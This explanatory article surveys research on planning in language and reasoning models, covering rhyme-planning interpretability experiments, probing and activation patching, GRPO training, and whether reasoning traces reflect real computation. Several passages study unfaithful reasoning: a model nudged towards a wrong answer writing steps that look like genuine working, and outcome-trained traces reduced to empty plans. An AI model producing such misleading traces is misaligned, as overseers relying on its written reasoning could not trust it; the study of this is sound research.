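# Explicit planning in reasoning models and how it changes the interpretation of their behaviour

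## What counts as a plan, and what counts as a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long intermediate text before it answers. The training is usually reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to make rewarded outputs more likely. Earlier language models either answered at once or wrote a short series of steps when asked. Much of a reasoning model's intermediate text looks like planning, because it describes a method, the start of an attempt, a difficulty and then another method. A written plan looks like a record of how the model arrived at its answer, and such a record would make failures much easier to foresee and explain. Researchers disagree about how far the text can be trusted as that kind of record. Some of the disagreement seems to come from using "plan" and "chain of thought" for several different things.

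### How a language model produces text

Reasoning models generate text in the same way as earlier language models. In each run, called a forward pass, the network takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

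Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Show Your Work* that a model that has to answer immediately cannot use more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of computation. If the model writes other tokens first, it gets more forward passes before it answers, and it can refer back to what it has written.

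*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) stresses that each forward pass differs from the previous one only by one extra token. This is true of the input, but the network can also draw on its hidden activations at earlier positions, which are the numbers it computed while processing earlier tokens. The text so far completely determines those numbers, yet they can hold information that readers cannot find in the text.

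### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone asks for the quickest walk from a station to a museum and describes three routes, each with two legs. The legs take 4 and 3 minutes through the market, 5 and 6 through the park, and 6 and 4 along the river. They also mention that roadworks have closed the street between the market and the museum, so the right answer is the river route, at 10 minutes.

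In direct answering, the model writes no intermediate steps. Its whole reply might be "Walk through the market", which is wrong, but direct answers can also be right. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) call the usual way of getting such replies standard prompting, in which the prompt contains a few questions with only their answers and the model continues the pattern.

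The same model will write steps if the prompt asks for them, either explicitly or by showing worked examples. It might then reply, "The market street is closed. The park takes 5 + 6 = 11 minutes and the river takes 6 + 4 = 10. Walk along the river." This reply and the direct one come from the same network, given different prompts.

A reasoning model writes at length without being asked to, because training has made that its normal way to begin. For the museum question, it might start: "I'll add up the market route first, since its streets are short. 4 + 3 = 7. Wait, the street from the market to the museum is closed, so that route is out. I need to compare the other two." It would then add up the park and river routes, perhaps check again whether roadworks affect either of them, and give the answer. The complete intermediate text of one such run is called a reasoning trace. Kambhampati and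 colleagues prefer "derivational trace" because they think the usual term assumes that the text is reasoning, which ought to be proved. The usual term is harmless if it is used only as a name.

"Chain of thought" can mean either the steps a model writes when a prompt asks for them or the trace a reasoning model is trained to produce. The distinction matters in comparisons, because when a reasoning model beats an earlier model that answered directly, simply asking the earlier model for steps might have produced some or all of the gain.

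### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye and colleagues trained models on examples that included the intermediate working, which they called a scratchpad. An example for the sum 29 + 57 wrote down every digit and carry in order. A model fine-tuned this way evaluated 50.7% of polynomials correctly, compared with 31.8% for one trained to answer directly.

Wei and colleagues got a similar effect in January 2022 without any retraining. When they put eight worked examples into the prompt, the largest GPT and PaLM models solved more than twice as many problems in GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, as they did when answering directly. Small models gained nothing because the steps they wrote were fluent but made no sense. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison traces the simpler method of adding "think step by step" to the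 question to a May 2022 paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*.

Some authors still distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats a scratchpad as a workspace where later steps reuse stored results, whereas the values in a chain of thought merely appear one after another. The difference seems small in practice. The survey makes a more useful point when it says that neither method keeps several candidate solutions open at the same time. The museum trace above also takes one route at a time, dropping the first before moving to the others in a single run of text.

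OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and change approach when one was failing. Willison called such models a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompt, which fairly describes the format but leaves out the training. Edd Gent wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2025 that developers train these models by having them produce chains of thought and rewarding those that lead to the best final answers. OpenAI kept o1's raw traces from users and showed them a summary written by a model. It has since retired the preview version from its API and lists o1 as deprecated.

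Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model whose traces anyone could read in full. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which had to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward depended on the correctness of the answer and on this format, but not on the content of the reasoning. During training the responses grew longer and included more checking and more alternative approaches. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because the template instructed the model to reason first from the start of training, the 15.6% seems closer to what a model scores when asked to reason in steps than to what it scores when answering directly. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the effect of training than a comparison with direct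 answers would be.

Reasoning is built into current frontier models and is adjustable. Users cannot switch it off in Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*) or GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *Using GPT-6*), although some smaller GPT-6 models still have a setting without it. Models can also reason while using tools such as browsers and code. Claude models can write further reasoning between tool calls (Anthropic, *Steering thinking*), and GPT-6 models can continue reasoning while a tool is still running.

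A reply from one of these models may still come without a trace, because Claude models can skip the reasoning on simple requests even when the feature is on. We therefore need to check each run, not just the model's name, to tell whether the model answered directly, wrote out steps because the prompt requested them, or produced the kind of trace it was trained to produce.

### Implicit and explicit plans

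A model that answers directly writes no plan, but it may still have one in some sense. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines this sense precisely, using the idea of goal tokens, the words that the text is heading for. In forward planning, the model creates a representation at an earlier position in the text that encodes something about goal tokens at a later position. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to generate the tokens in between.

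If a model gives the direct answer "Walk through the market", it has planned forward if the hidden activations at the end of the question already encode "market". It has also planned backward if that information makes "through" more likely than "along", because people walk through a market but along a river. Maar and colleagues ran a test of this kind with "a" and "an" before a noun. "Forward" and "backward" refer here to the order of the tokens, not to whether a search for a route starts at the station or at the museum.

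Under these definitions, planning is implicit when the representation is in the model's hidden activations and explicit when it is in the model's output. Planning is successful when the early representation causally influences the production of the goal tokens and the tokens in between make the goal tokens more likely. A classifier that could read "market" from the activations would not show that the causal condition is met, since the information might be present without affecting anything.

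An explicit plan can exist alongside an implicit one that has a different goal. In an example from Maar and colleagues, a prompt nudges a model towards a wrong answer, and the model then writes steps that lead to it. They count this as implicit planning because the model must have represented the answer in some form before it wrote the steps. The steps would look like ordinary working to a reader.

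### Plans, calculations, checks and justifications

A plan is a statement of what the model will do, and a trace also contains other kinds of statements. In the museum trace, "I need to compare the other two" is a plan, though an empty one if no comparison follows. "4 + 3 = 7" is a calculation. The sentence about the closed street is a check, which tests a result against the question. If the model adds after its answer that the river is best because it is the shortest open route, that is a justification.

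Explicit plans are older than reasoning models. In one of the worked examples in the paper by Wei and colleagues, a user asks a robot for something that is not a fruit. The example explains that an energy bar would do, then gives a numbered plan to find the energy bar, pick it up, find the user and put it down. Intermediate text can also be long without containing a plan. The addition scratchpads of Nye and colleagues record digits and carries from right to left but never state what comes next, because the training examples had already fixed the procedure.

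Wei and colleagues also had models give the answer first and the chain of thought afterwards. Accuracy was about the same as with direct answering, so the benefit came from having the steps in place before the answer. Text that follows an answer can only justify it. Steps that come before an answer may be the working that produced it, but they may also be justification, as with the nudging prompt.

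Checks are hard to classify from their wording alone. *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces a trace in which the model, working on an equation with nested square roots, breaks off with "Wait, wait", calls this an "aha moment" and says it will re-evaluate step by step. It then squares both sides of the equation, just as it had at the start of its first attempt. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a person's "aha" can mark a sudden change of mind, but that there is no basis for reading a model's "aha" the same way. Whether or not one fully accepts their argument, a sentence that sounds like a change of plan is evidence of one only if the model then does something different.

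Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish the raw trace from both the summary that a company shows in its place, which is produced afterwards, and the tool call. If the model queried a map service about closed streets, the query would be an action with consequences outside the model, and an observer could see what it did without interpreting the model's prose.

### Modelling, predicting and explaining

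Someone trying to understand such a system may have any of three goals, and achieving one does not guarantee achieving the others.

Modelling a system means having a general account of how it gets from questions to answers, one we can use to predict what it would do if the circumstances changed. "It adds up the time for every open route and takes the shortest" is a simple model of this kind. It implies that the answer would switch to the park if the second leg along the river took 9 minutes instead of 4, which anyone with access to the system can check. The trace may suggest such an account, but we have to test it by seeing what the system does on altered maps.

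Predicting a model's errors doesn't require knowing their cause. Someone who had noticed that a model often fails on maps with a closed street could forecast its failures quite well. No trace exists before a run begins, so a forecast made then has to rest on the question and on earlier runs. Once the run is under way, the trace could help if the observer can see it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a study of o1, had to use the number of hidden tokens because OpenAI released that number but withheld the text. Anthropic's current interface also reports how many tokens the reasoning took, and returns either a summary of the reasoning or no reasoning text.

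Written steps can help researchers explain a model's wrong answers. Nye and colleagues found that reading scratchpads helped them to identify common errors, which they could then correct by changing the format. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led LaMDA, a Google model, to wrong answers. They judged 46% of them almost correct, with only a minor mistake such as an arithmetic error or a missing step, and found serious failures of understanding or coherence in the rest. They could not have made this distinction if the model had given only its final answers.

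Such a reading shows where the text goes wrong, but it doesn't establish that the answer went wrong for that reason. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but added that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They also found faulty reasoning in two of 50 chains that ended in a correct answer. Suppose a trace on the museum question never mentions the roadworks and ends by recommending the market. The natural explanation is that the model overlooked the closure. One way to test this is to insert the missing sentence into the trace and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes to the river, the explanation has some support. If the model still recommends the market, the omission probably didn't cause the error.

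## How a model can plan without writing a plan

A model that answers directly writes no reasoning trace, so we can't test an explanation by inserting a missing sentence into one. Any plan the model had was in its hidden activations. Researchers have looked for such plans mainly in rhyming couplets, because the last word of the second line has to both rhyme and make sense, and a writer who picks that word early can build the line towards it. In all the couplet experiments below, the model wrote the second line straight after the first, so the results concern direct answering.

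### A couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line word by word and finding a rhyme only at the end. The alternative was that it had "rabbit" available before it wrote "His".

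To find out, they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate much of the model's internal computation using 30 million features. A feature is a component that often becomes active for one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. They then worked backwards from the output "rabbit" to the features that contributed to it.

Much of the contribution came from the newline token that ends the first line. Features active on the word "it" activated features for rhymes with that sound. These activated features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features made the model more likely to write "rabbit".

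The "rabbit" features also affected the words leading up to "rabbit". When the researchers traced the word "like", they found that these features promoted a group of features that tend to come before phrases such as "like a", so the planned word helped determine the comparison that led to it.

These findings come from the imitation, which copies Haiku imperfectly, so the researchers also intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku ended the line with "habit" and changed the middle of the line to fit. Maar and colleagues give the new version as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer includes the comparison to a rabbit.

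Lindsey and colleagues also inserted words that the model had not been considering. They took a feature for "green" from another poem and injected either that feature or one for "rabbit" in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", Haiku had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but reads like a line written to end in that word. One "rabbit" injection produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the features seem to represent some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

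This is good evidence that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but much weaker evidence of how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder had missed them or because the model doesn't always plan. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that their published examples are successes.

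### Rhymes and answers in 23 open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Haiku experiment, because the model is proprietary. Training a transcoder also takes days on a powerful processor, even for a modest model. Maar and colleagues therefore designed simpler tests and ran them on 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

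One test of forward planning used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". For each family, the researchers averaged a model's activations at the end of many first lines. Then, in a technique called steering, they subtracted one family's average from a target family's, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to the activations at a single token while the model was working on a new couplet. If the second line then rhymes with the target family, the activations at that token must have carried information that affected a word several tokens later.

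Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced a correct rhyme without steering. The clear exceptions were two base models (models without instruction tuning) that rhymed badly to begin with.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. If a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" often returns "trick" or a word that rhymes with it, it must be getting the rhyme from the wording of that line, because the first line is gone. All the models recovered the rhyme more often than chance would predict. They recovered the new rhyme from lines written under steering about as reliably as they recovered the original rhyme from ordinary lines.

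The models also passed the test with "a" and "an" before a noun. For example, steering a model from "elephant" towards "whale" at the end of a question changed its answer and made it write "an" less often and "a" more often. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) draw more cautious conclusions in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They also found features that represent a coming noun, such as "accountant", and cause the model to write "an" before it. But they describe these mechanisms as only nascent in the 4-billion and 8-billion models. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, though even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

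Some of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of token. The last word of the first line is the word the model has to rhyme with. If steering makes the rest of the network process "sick" as "pain", the model will rhyme with "pain" whether it selected its own word early or only used the first line's ending when it needed a rhyme. The deleted-word test shows that the middle of the line also changes, but a model could produce that effect by using the old rhyme sound at each step, without having selected a particular word.

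The newline is a better place to look because it has no sound of its own, so any information about rhyme there was added by the model. When Maar and colleagues steered at the newline, they found a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Even in those models, planning did not depend on the newline alone. When the researchers stopped later tokens in Gemma3 27B from drawing on the newline, the model could still plan well by using the last word. It could also manage without the last word if it had the newline. Only blocking both seriously impaired its planning. In Gemma2 9B, they traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, which are components that copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Changing the output of those two heads alone reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect in the four couplets they analysed.

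### Information that a model holds but does not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish two easily confused claims. A position has a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe (a small classifier trained to read one kind of information from activations) can decode the coming rhyme word there much better than elsewhere. A position meets the stricter standard of a "causally active planning site" if replacing its activations with those from a run heading for a different rhyme substantially redirects the output.

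In ordinary text, the probes' accuracy fell steadily the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, yet a probe at the newline predicted it far better than that baseline. The newline probe also did better than a probe one token later, whereas a signal that simply built up as the rhyme approached would have been stronger at the later token. In Gemma-3, the newline's advantage over the next token rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the advantage was clear in the largest models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

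A probe could produce a result like this even if the model isn't planning. If the newline draws heavily on the last word of the first line, its activations will contain information about that word's sound, and the probe can detect it even if the model never uses it again.

Replacing activations can rule this out. Ma and Rui paired first lines that differed only in their rhyme word, such as one ending in "fright" and one in "fear". They ran the model on the "fear" line and saved its activations at one position. Then they ran it on the "fright" line and substituted the saved activations at the same position. In one successful case, the model finished the couplet with "someone would appear", even though the prompt still ended in "fright".

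For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of times the second line switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers at that position.

| Model | Probe finds a clear signal at the newline | Switch after replacement at the last word | Switch after replacement at the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Yes | 90% | 0% |
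| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 76% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 53% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | 75% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 79% | 0% |

Only Gemma-3-27B passed the stricter test at the newline. When the researchers replaced one layer at a time in this model, the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme in the early layers, and the newline took over at around layer 30. They traced this shift to five attention heads, which accounted for about 90% of the largest effect produced by replacing any single layer at the newline. Every other model kept using the rhyme word itself throughout the second line.

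Size alone can't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model. The result comes from only five pairs of prompts and one kind of task, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B, the other model in which Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the newline. Still, the gap between 67% and 1% or 2% is too wide to dismiss as noise. Someone using only probes would have wrongly concluded that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B have the same planning site as Gemma-3-27B.

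*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) gives more reason to question the Haiku result. It applied transcoders to open models that it describes as two to three orders of magnitude smaller. Across 8,640 lines, no intervention at the newline changed the rhyme, but the same interventions did change it when applied where the model produced the rhyming word. A separate test without transcoders also found nothing at the newline.

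The paper also weakens one argument for planning in Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues' observation that steering worked only at the newline. Steering also worked at only one position in the smaller models, but that was simply where any such intervention had the most effect. An effect confined to one token is therefore not in itself a sign of planning. The stronger evidence from Haiku is that the effective token came before the second line and that steering there changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The smaller models may have lacked a plan at the newline because of their size, which is one explanation the paper considers.

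### Preparation or by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways that training a network to predict the next token could also lead it to prepare for later ones.

A model may compute information that helps with later tokens for two reasons. The first is pre-caching. During training, an error at one position also adjusts the computations at earlier positions, because later positions draw on the earlier activations. The network can therefore learn to compute something that is useful only later. The second is breadcrumbs, where the features that best predict the next token may happen to help with later tokens as well. For example, a feature that marks a text as a poem helps to predict the next word and will still help ten words later.

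Wu and colleagues trained some models "myopically" to distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs. A myopic model can still draw on earlier activations, but training never adjusts those activations to improve later predictions. It can therefore use breadcrumbs, but it isn't trained to pre-cache. The myopia gap, which is the difference in performance between an ordinary model and a myopic one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

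They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position n the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is either 0 or 1, and must output

yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

When the switch is off, the model only has to repeat the current number. When it is on, the model needs the sines of the previous ten numbers, which are hard to compute all at once. It is easier to compute each sine when its number arrives and store it, although that sine doesn't affect the current output. Probes showed that ordinary models did this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which gave each stored value roughly a one in ten chance of ever being needed. In that version, the ordinary model's error was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10, not far below the 1.26 that a model would get by always answering zero.

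The result was different for ordinary language. A small GPT-2 model trained normally had a loss of 3.28 (lower is better), a myopic one had 3.40, and one that could not use earlier positions at all had 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, which suggests that GPT-2 relied mostly on breadcrumbs. When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

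A third possibility is that some of what looks like preparation comes from computation that is useful at other positions. A network uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature where that feature is useful, it may compute it elsewhere too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. They studied a model trained to predict legal moves in Othello, which also learns to represent squares that have no effect on the next move. By tracking the training signal, they estimated that circuit sharing contributed more to those representations than pre-caching did.

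These explanations concern how a representation arose, not whether the model uses it. If the representation of "rabbit" at the newline changes the choice of "like", it functions as a plan however it arose. Breadcrumbs also seem an unlikely source for it, since knowing that a line will end in "rabbit" barely helps predict that it begins with "His".

The small gap in GPT-2 is also an average over ordinary text, much of which may not need any planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. In text generated from a formal grammar, a model's computation before its first output token was informative mainly about the next few tokens, but in path-finding problems it was also informative about much later ones. So a model that plans only a word or two ahead in most prose could plan further ahead in a task that needs it.

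### What the activations at a prompt reveal about the response

A rhyme is only one word, but Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, asked whether activations at the end of a prompt also carry information about the response as a whole. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruct version. The instruct versions were tuned to follow instructions but not trained to produce long reasoning traces.

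They recorded the activations before the model had written anything, let it respond, and trained probes to predict six properties of the response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a mathematical problem
- which animal the model would introduce into a story
- which option it would choose in a multiple-choice question after a short explanation
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
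- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

Some of these tasks asked the model to answer directly, while others asked it to write steps or an explanation first. Probes predicted all six properties better than chance, and probes trained on one set of questions still worked on another. Within a model family, probes predicted better on larger models, but they did not necessarily do better on a larger model from one family than on a smaller one from another.

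Dong and colleagues also probed two of the properties, the choice of animal and the correctness of the answer, while the response was in progress. The probes' accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. The researchers suggest that the model begins with an outline, then works more locally, and finally has written enough for the outcome to be clear.

When asked to estimate the length of their answers, the base models gave figures with almost no relation to the true length, and most instruct models did only slightly better. Probes on the same models' activations predicted the length much better. Asking a model what it is about to write is therefore a poor substitute for probing its activations.

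Dong and colleagues call all this planning, which seems too strong. Some questions obviously need a long answer, and some mathematical problems obviously need many steps, so a probe may be detecting the kind of question instead of a decision about the response. Such a probe would still work on new questions with the same signs. Dong and colleagues accept that they have not established whether these representations influence the response. This matters because in both Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, information about the rhyme was readable at the newline, but replacing it changed almost nothing.

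This matters less for prediction. If activations at the end of a prompt indicate that the answer will probably be wrong, an observer who can see them has that warning before the model writes its first word.

### Explaining an answer that came with no plan

An earlier language model that answered directly could therefore have a plan without writing one, and the finished text was a poor guide to whether it did. "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" reads the same whether the model had "rabbit" in its activations from the start or chose it at the last moment. The deleted-word test, which also uses only a model's outputs, reveals a little more. It can show that a line leads towards its rhyme, but not that "habit" was also a candidate, or that the model would have dropped the comparison if it had ended the line with "habit". Lindsey and colleagues learned both of these things by examining and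 changing the model's activations.

This meant that most users could not explain what such models did. They could still use earlier runs to predict errors, but only the developer could examine the internals of a closed model. Even the developer's understanding was partial, because the transcoder method often produced no satisfying result.

The plans that researchers have confirmed by intervention in language models are also small: a rhyme, a noun, the article before it. If a model answers the museum question with "Walk through the market", these experiments make it plausible that "market" was in its activations before it wrote "Walk", but they give no reason to think it had compared the three routes.

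## How training produces long reasoning, and what it changes in the text

Unlike the models in the couplet experiments, a reasoning model writes a long trace before it answers. The usual training method shapes that trace indirectly, by grading the final answer.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A program can check the answers to some questions, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code on test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a simple way to train on such questions. The model writes 16 complete responses to each question, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random. A program then scores every response for a correct answer and for the required format. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that the tokens in the better responses become more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

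"Better" here means better than the other responses to the same question. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each response i an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The rarer outcome always has the larger effect per trace. Suppose a model writes eight traces for the museum question and gets a reward of 1 for recommending the river and 0 for anything else. If two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct trace gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven are correct, each correct trace gets only about +0.38, while the one wrong trace gets about −2.65.

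If all eight traces succeed or all eight fail, none is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from the question. A later variant, DAPO, therefore discards questions that produce no successful response, according to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Another variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so introduces a bias. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from an earlier version.

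None of this rewards length. R1-Zero's traces probably grew because longer ones with more checking were more often correct, so the checks also received positive advantages. The length limit also mattered. When DeepSeek raised it from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, both response length and accuracy jumped.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek first trained the released model, R1, on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. It then added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language, although this slightly reduced performance. R1's traces can read like a person thinking aloud partly because DeepSeek chose training examples written that way.

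### What the reward leaves out

GRPO computes one advantage for the whole response and applies it to every token. Suppose one of the two successful museum traces adds up the open routes and picks the shortest. The other begins "I'll compare all the routes", but answers with the river route without comparing any. Both traces get an advantage of +1.73, so the empty plan becomes more likely too. A third trace might follow a sensible plan but make one addition error, and the tokens in its plan would then get −0.58.

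The formula does not compare the written plan with the computation that led to the answer, so training can favour accurate plans only where following them in writing makes a correct answer more likely.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruct model, with outcome rewards on 40 tasks from the ReasoningGym collection. To measure the causal importance of the reasoning, they cut each trace at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability of that answer given the full trace. A score near zero means the model would have given the same answer with almost none of the trace.

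This score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks ended with a score below 0.1. A second measure, whether another model could extract the answer from the trace without seeing the question, fell on 17 tasks. In a matrix-manipulation task, accuracy could improve while the traces collapsed into high-level or incomplete plans that still named a method but left out the working.

The researchers also trained the model to answer the same tasks directly. On tasks where both measures had ended low, answering directly worked about as well as reasoning first, or better, so the model hadn't needed the trace. Both measures reliably rose on tasks where training with reasoning raised accuracy by more than 50 points. This suggests that outcome rewards produce informative traces mainly when the model needs to write out its working to get the reward.

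The figure of 19 in 40 is weak evidence about larger models, since Yu and colleagues chose tasks that this small model could already partly solve. They also found two remedies. One was a little supervised training on good traces before the reinforcement learning. The other was to include the two measures in the reward, which improved both measures and left accuracy unchanged.

### Which statements become more common

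It is an open question whether training produces more plans when it doesn't reward them directly. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight were reasoning models and most of the others were instruct models; some took only text and some also took images. The researchers used a step-by-step prompt wherever a benchmark had one, so the comparison is mostly with steps written on request, not with direct answers.

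They collected 15,282 traces on six benchmarks and had GPT-4o mark each one for nine behaviours. The table covers four of these behaviours and gives the percentage of traces that showed each one, first for the reasoning models and then for the comparison models.

| Benchmark | Planning | Self-correction | Hypothesis testing | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91 / 92 | 55 / 13 | 43 / 13 | 44 / 8 |
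| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 87 / 84 | 45 / 7 | 34 / 8 | 53 / 10 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 74 / 50 | 22 / 3 | 26 / 6 | 25 / 4 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 64 / 39 | 55 / 4 | 22 / 4 | 52 / 7 |
| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 75 / 40 | 49 / 5 | 52 / 11 | 69 / 11 |
| VisualPuzzles | 63 / 67 | 51 / 15 | 43 / 18 | 85 / 28 |

Self-correction, hypothesis testing and expressed uncertainty are much more common in the reasoning models on every benchmark. Planning is about equally common on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, at 87–91% against 84–92%. Nyandwi and colleagues list planning among the behaviours that training leaves largely unchanged. This fits the results on those two benchmarks and VisualPuzzles, but the gaps in planning on LogiQA2, MathVista and MMMU are 24 to 35 points.

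"Planning" here means breaking a problem into explicit sub-steps. The measure records only whether a trace contains such a plan, so a trace with one plan counts the same as a trace with ten. On MATH-500, nearly every model already wrote at least one, so the measure had almost no room to rise. It can't show whether reasoning models revise their plans more often, although the self-correction figures suggest that they do.

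Longer traces have more room for every behaviour, but length doesn't explain the whole pattern. Among text traces of similar length, the three behaviours were still more common in reasoning models, except in the shortest group. The gap also persisted in models with up to 32 billion parameters. At that size, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL corrected itself in 61.3% of its MathVista responses, compared with 11.3% for the instruct version.

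A model can apparently also pick up the habit of writing "wait" from examples, without being rewarded for correct answers. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of OLMo-3 after supervised training but before reinforcement learning. The version prepared for reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, while the instruct version did so in 1.0%.

### Whether the added text goes with correct answers

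To see which behaviours go with success, Nyandwi and colleagues define the Behavioral Lift of a behaviour b:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

In the text models, 67.1% of traces with planning were correct, compared with 40.8% of those without it, a lift of 26.3 points. The lift was 12.4 points for self-correction, 1.0 for hypothesis testing and −13.9 for expressed uncertainty. These three behaviours differed most between the two kinds of model but had the lowest lifts. The highest lifts were for using the right domain knowledge (80.3) and for confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning (79.6), and neither was consistently more common in reasoning models.

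Those last two figures are hard to trust, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it marked the traces. It found well-matched confidence in only 0.6% of the text traces that ended in a wrong answer, but a judge that knows an answer is wrong will naturally rate the confidence behind it as misplaced. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that the label was also rare (3.4%) on lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. However, GPT-4o identified the lucky guesses too, also knowing the answer. The counts of self-correction seem more reliable, because recognising "that's not correct, let me rethink" doesn't require knowing the solution.

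Lift also doesn't show that a behaviour causes success, as the researchers acknowledge. A model may correct itself because it made a mistake, or express doubt because the question is hard. To control for difficulty, they generated eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems with two versions of Qwen3-4B and compared traces on the same problem. Traces with self-correction were correct more often than those without it, by 27 percentage points in the reasoning version and 8 in the instruct version. For planning, the differences were 12 and 14 points. In a similar test on MathVista, traces with and without planning had almost the same accuracy. Even on the same problem, a trace that is already going well may be more likely to contain a clear plan.

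The second measure, the Recovery Rate, asks how often a model still gets the right answer after something has gone wrong:

Recovery = P(correct | at least one failure in the trace)

The seven kinds of failure include invalid inferences and skipped steps. On MATH-500, reasoning models recovered from failures in 40.8% of cases and the comparison models in 17.8%. On LogiQA2, reasoning models recovered in 11.1% of cases and the comparison models in 24.5%. The comparison models were also more accurate on LogiQA2 (58.4% against 54.1%) and took more shortcuts. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that these shortcuts worked because quickly recognising an argument's form helps on this task.

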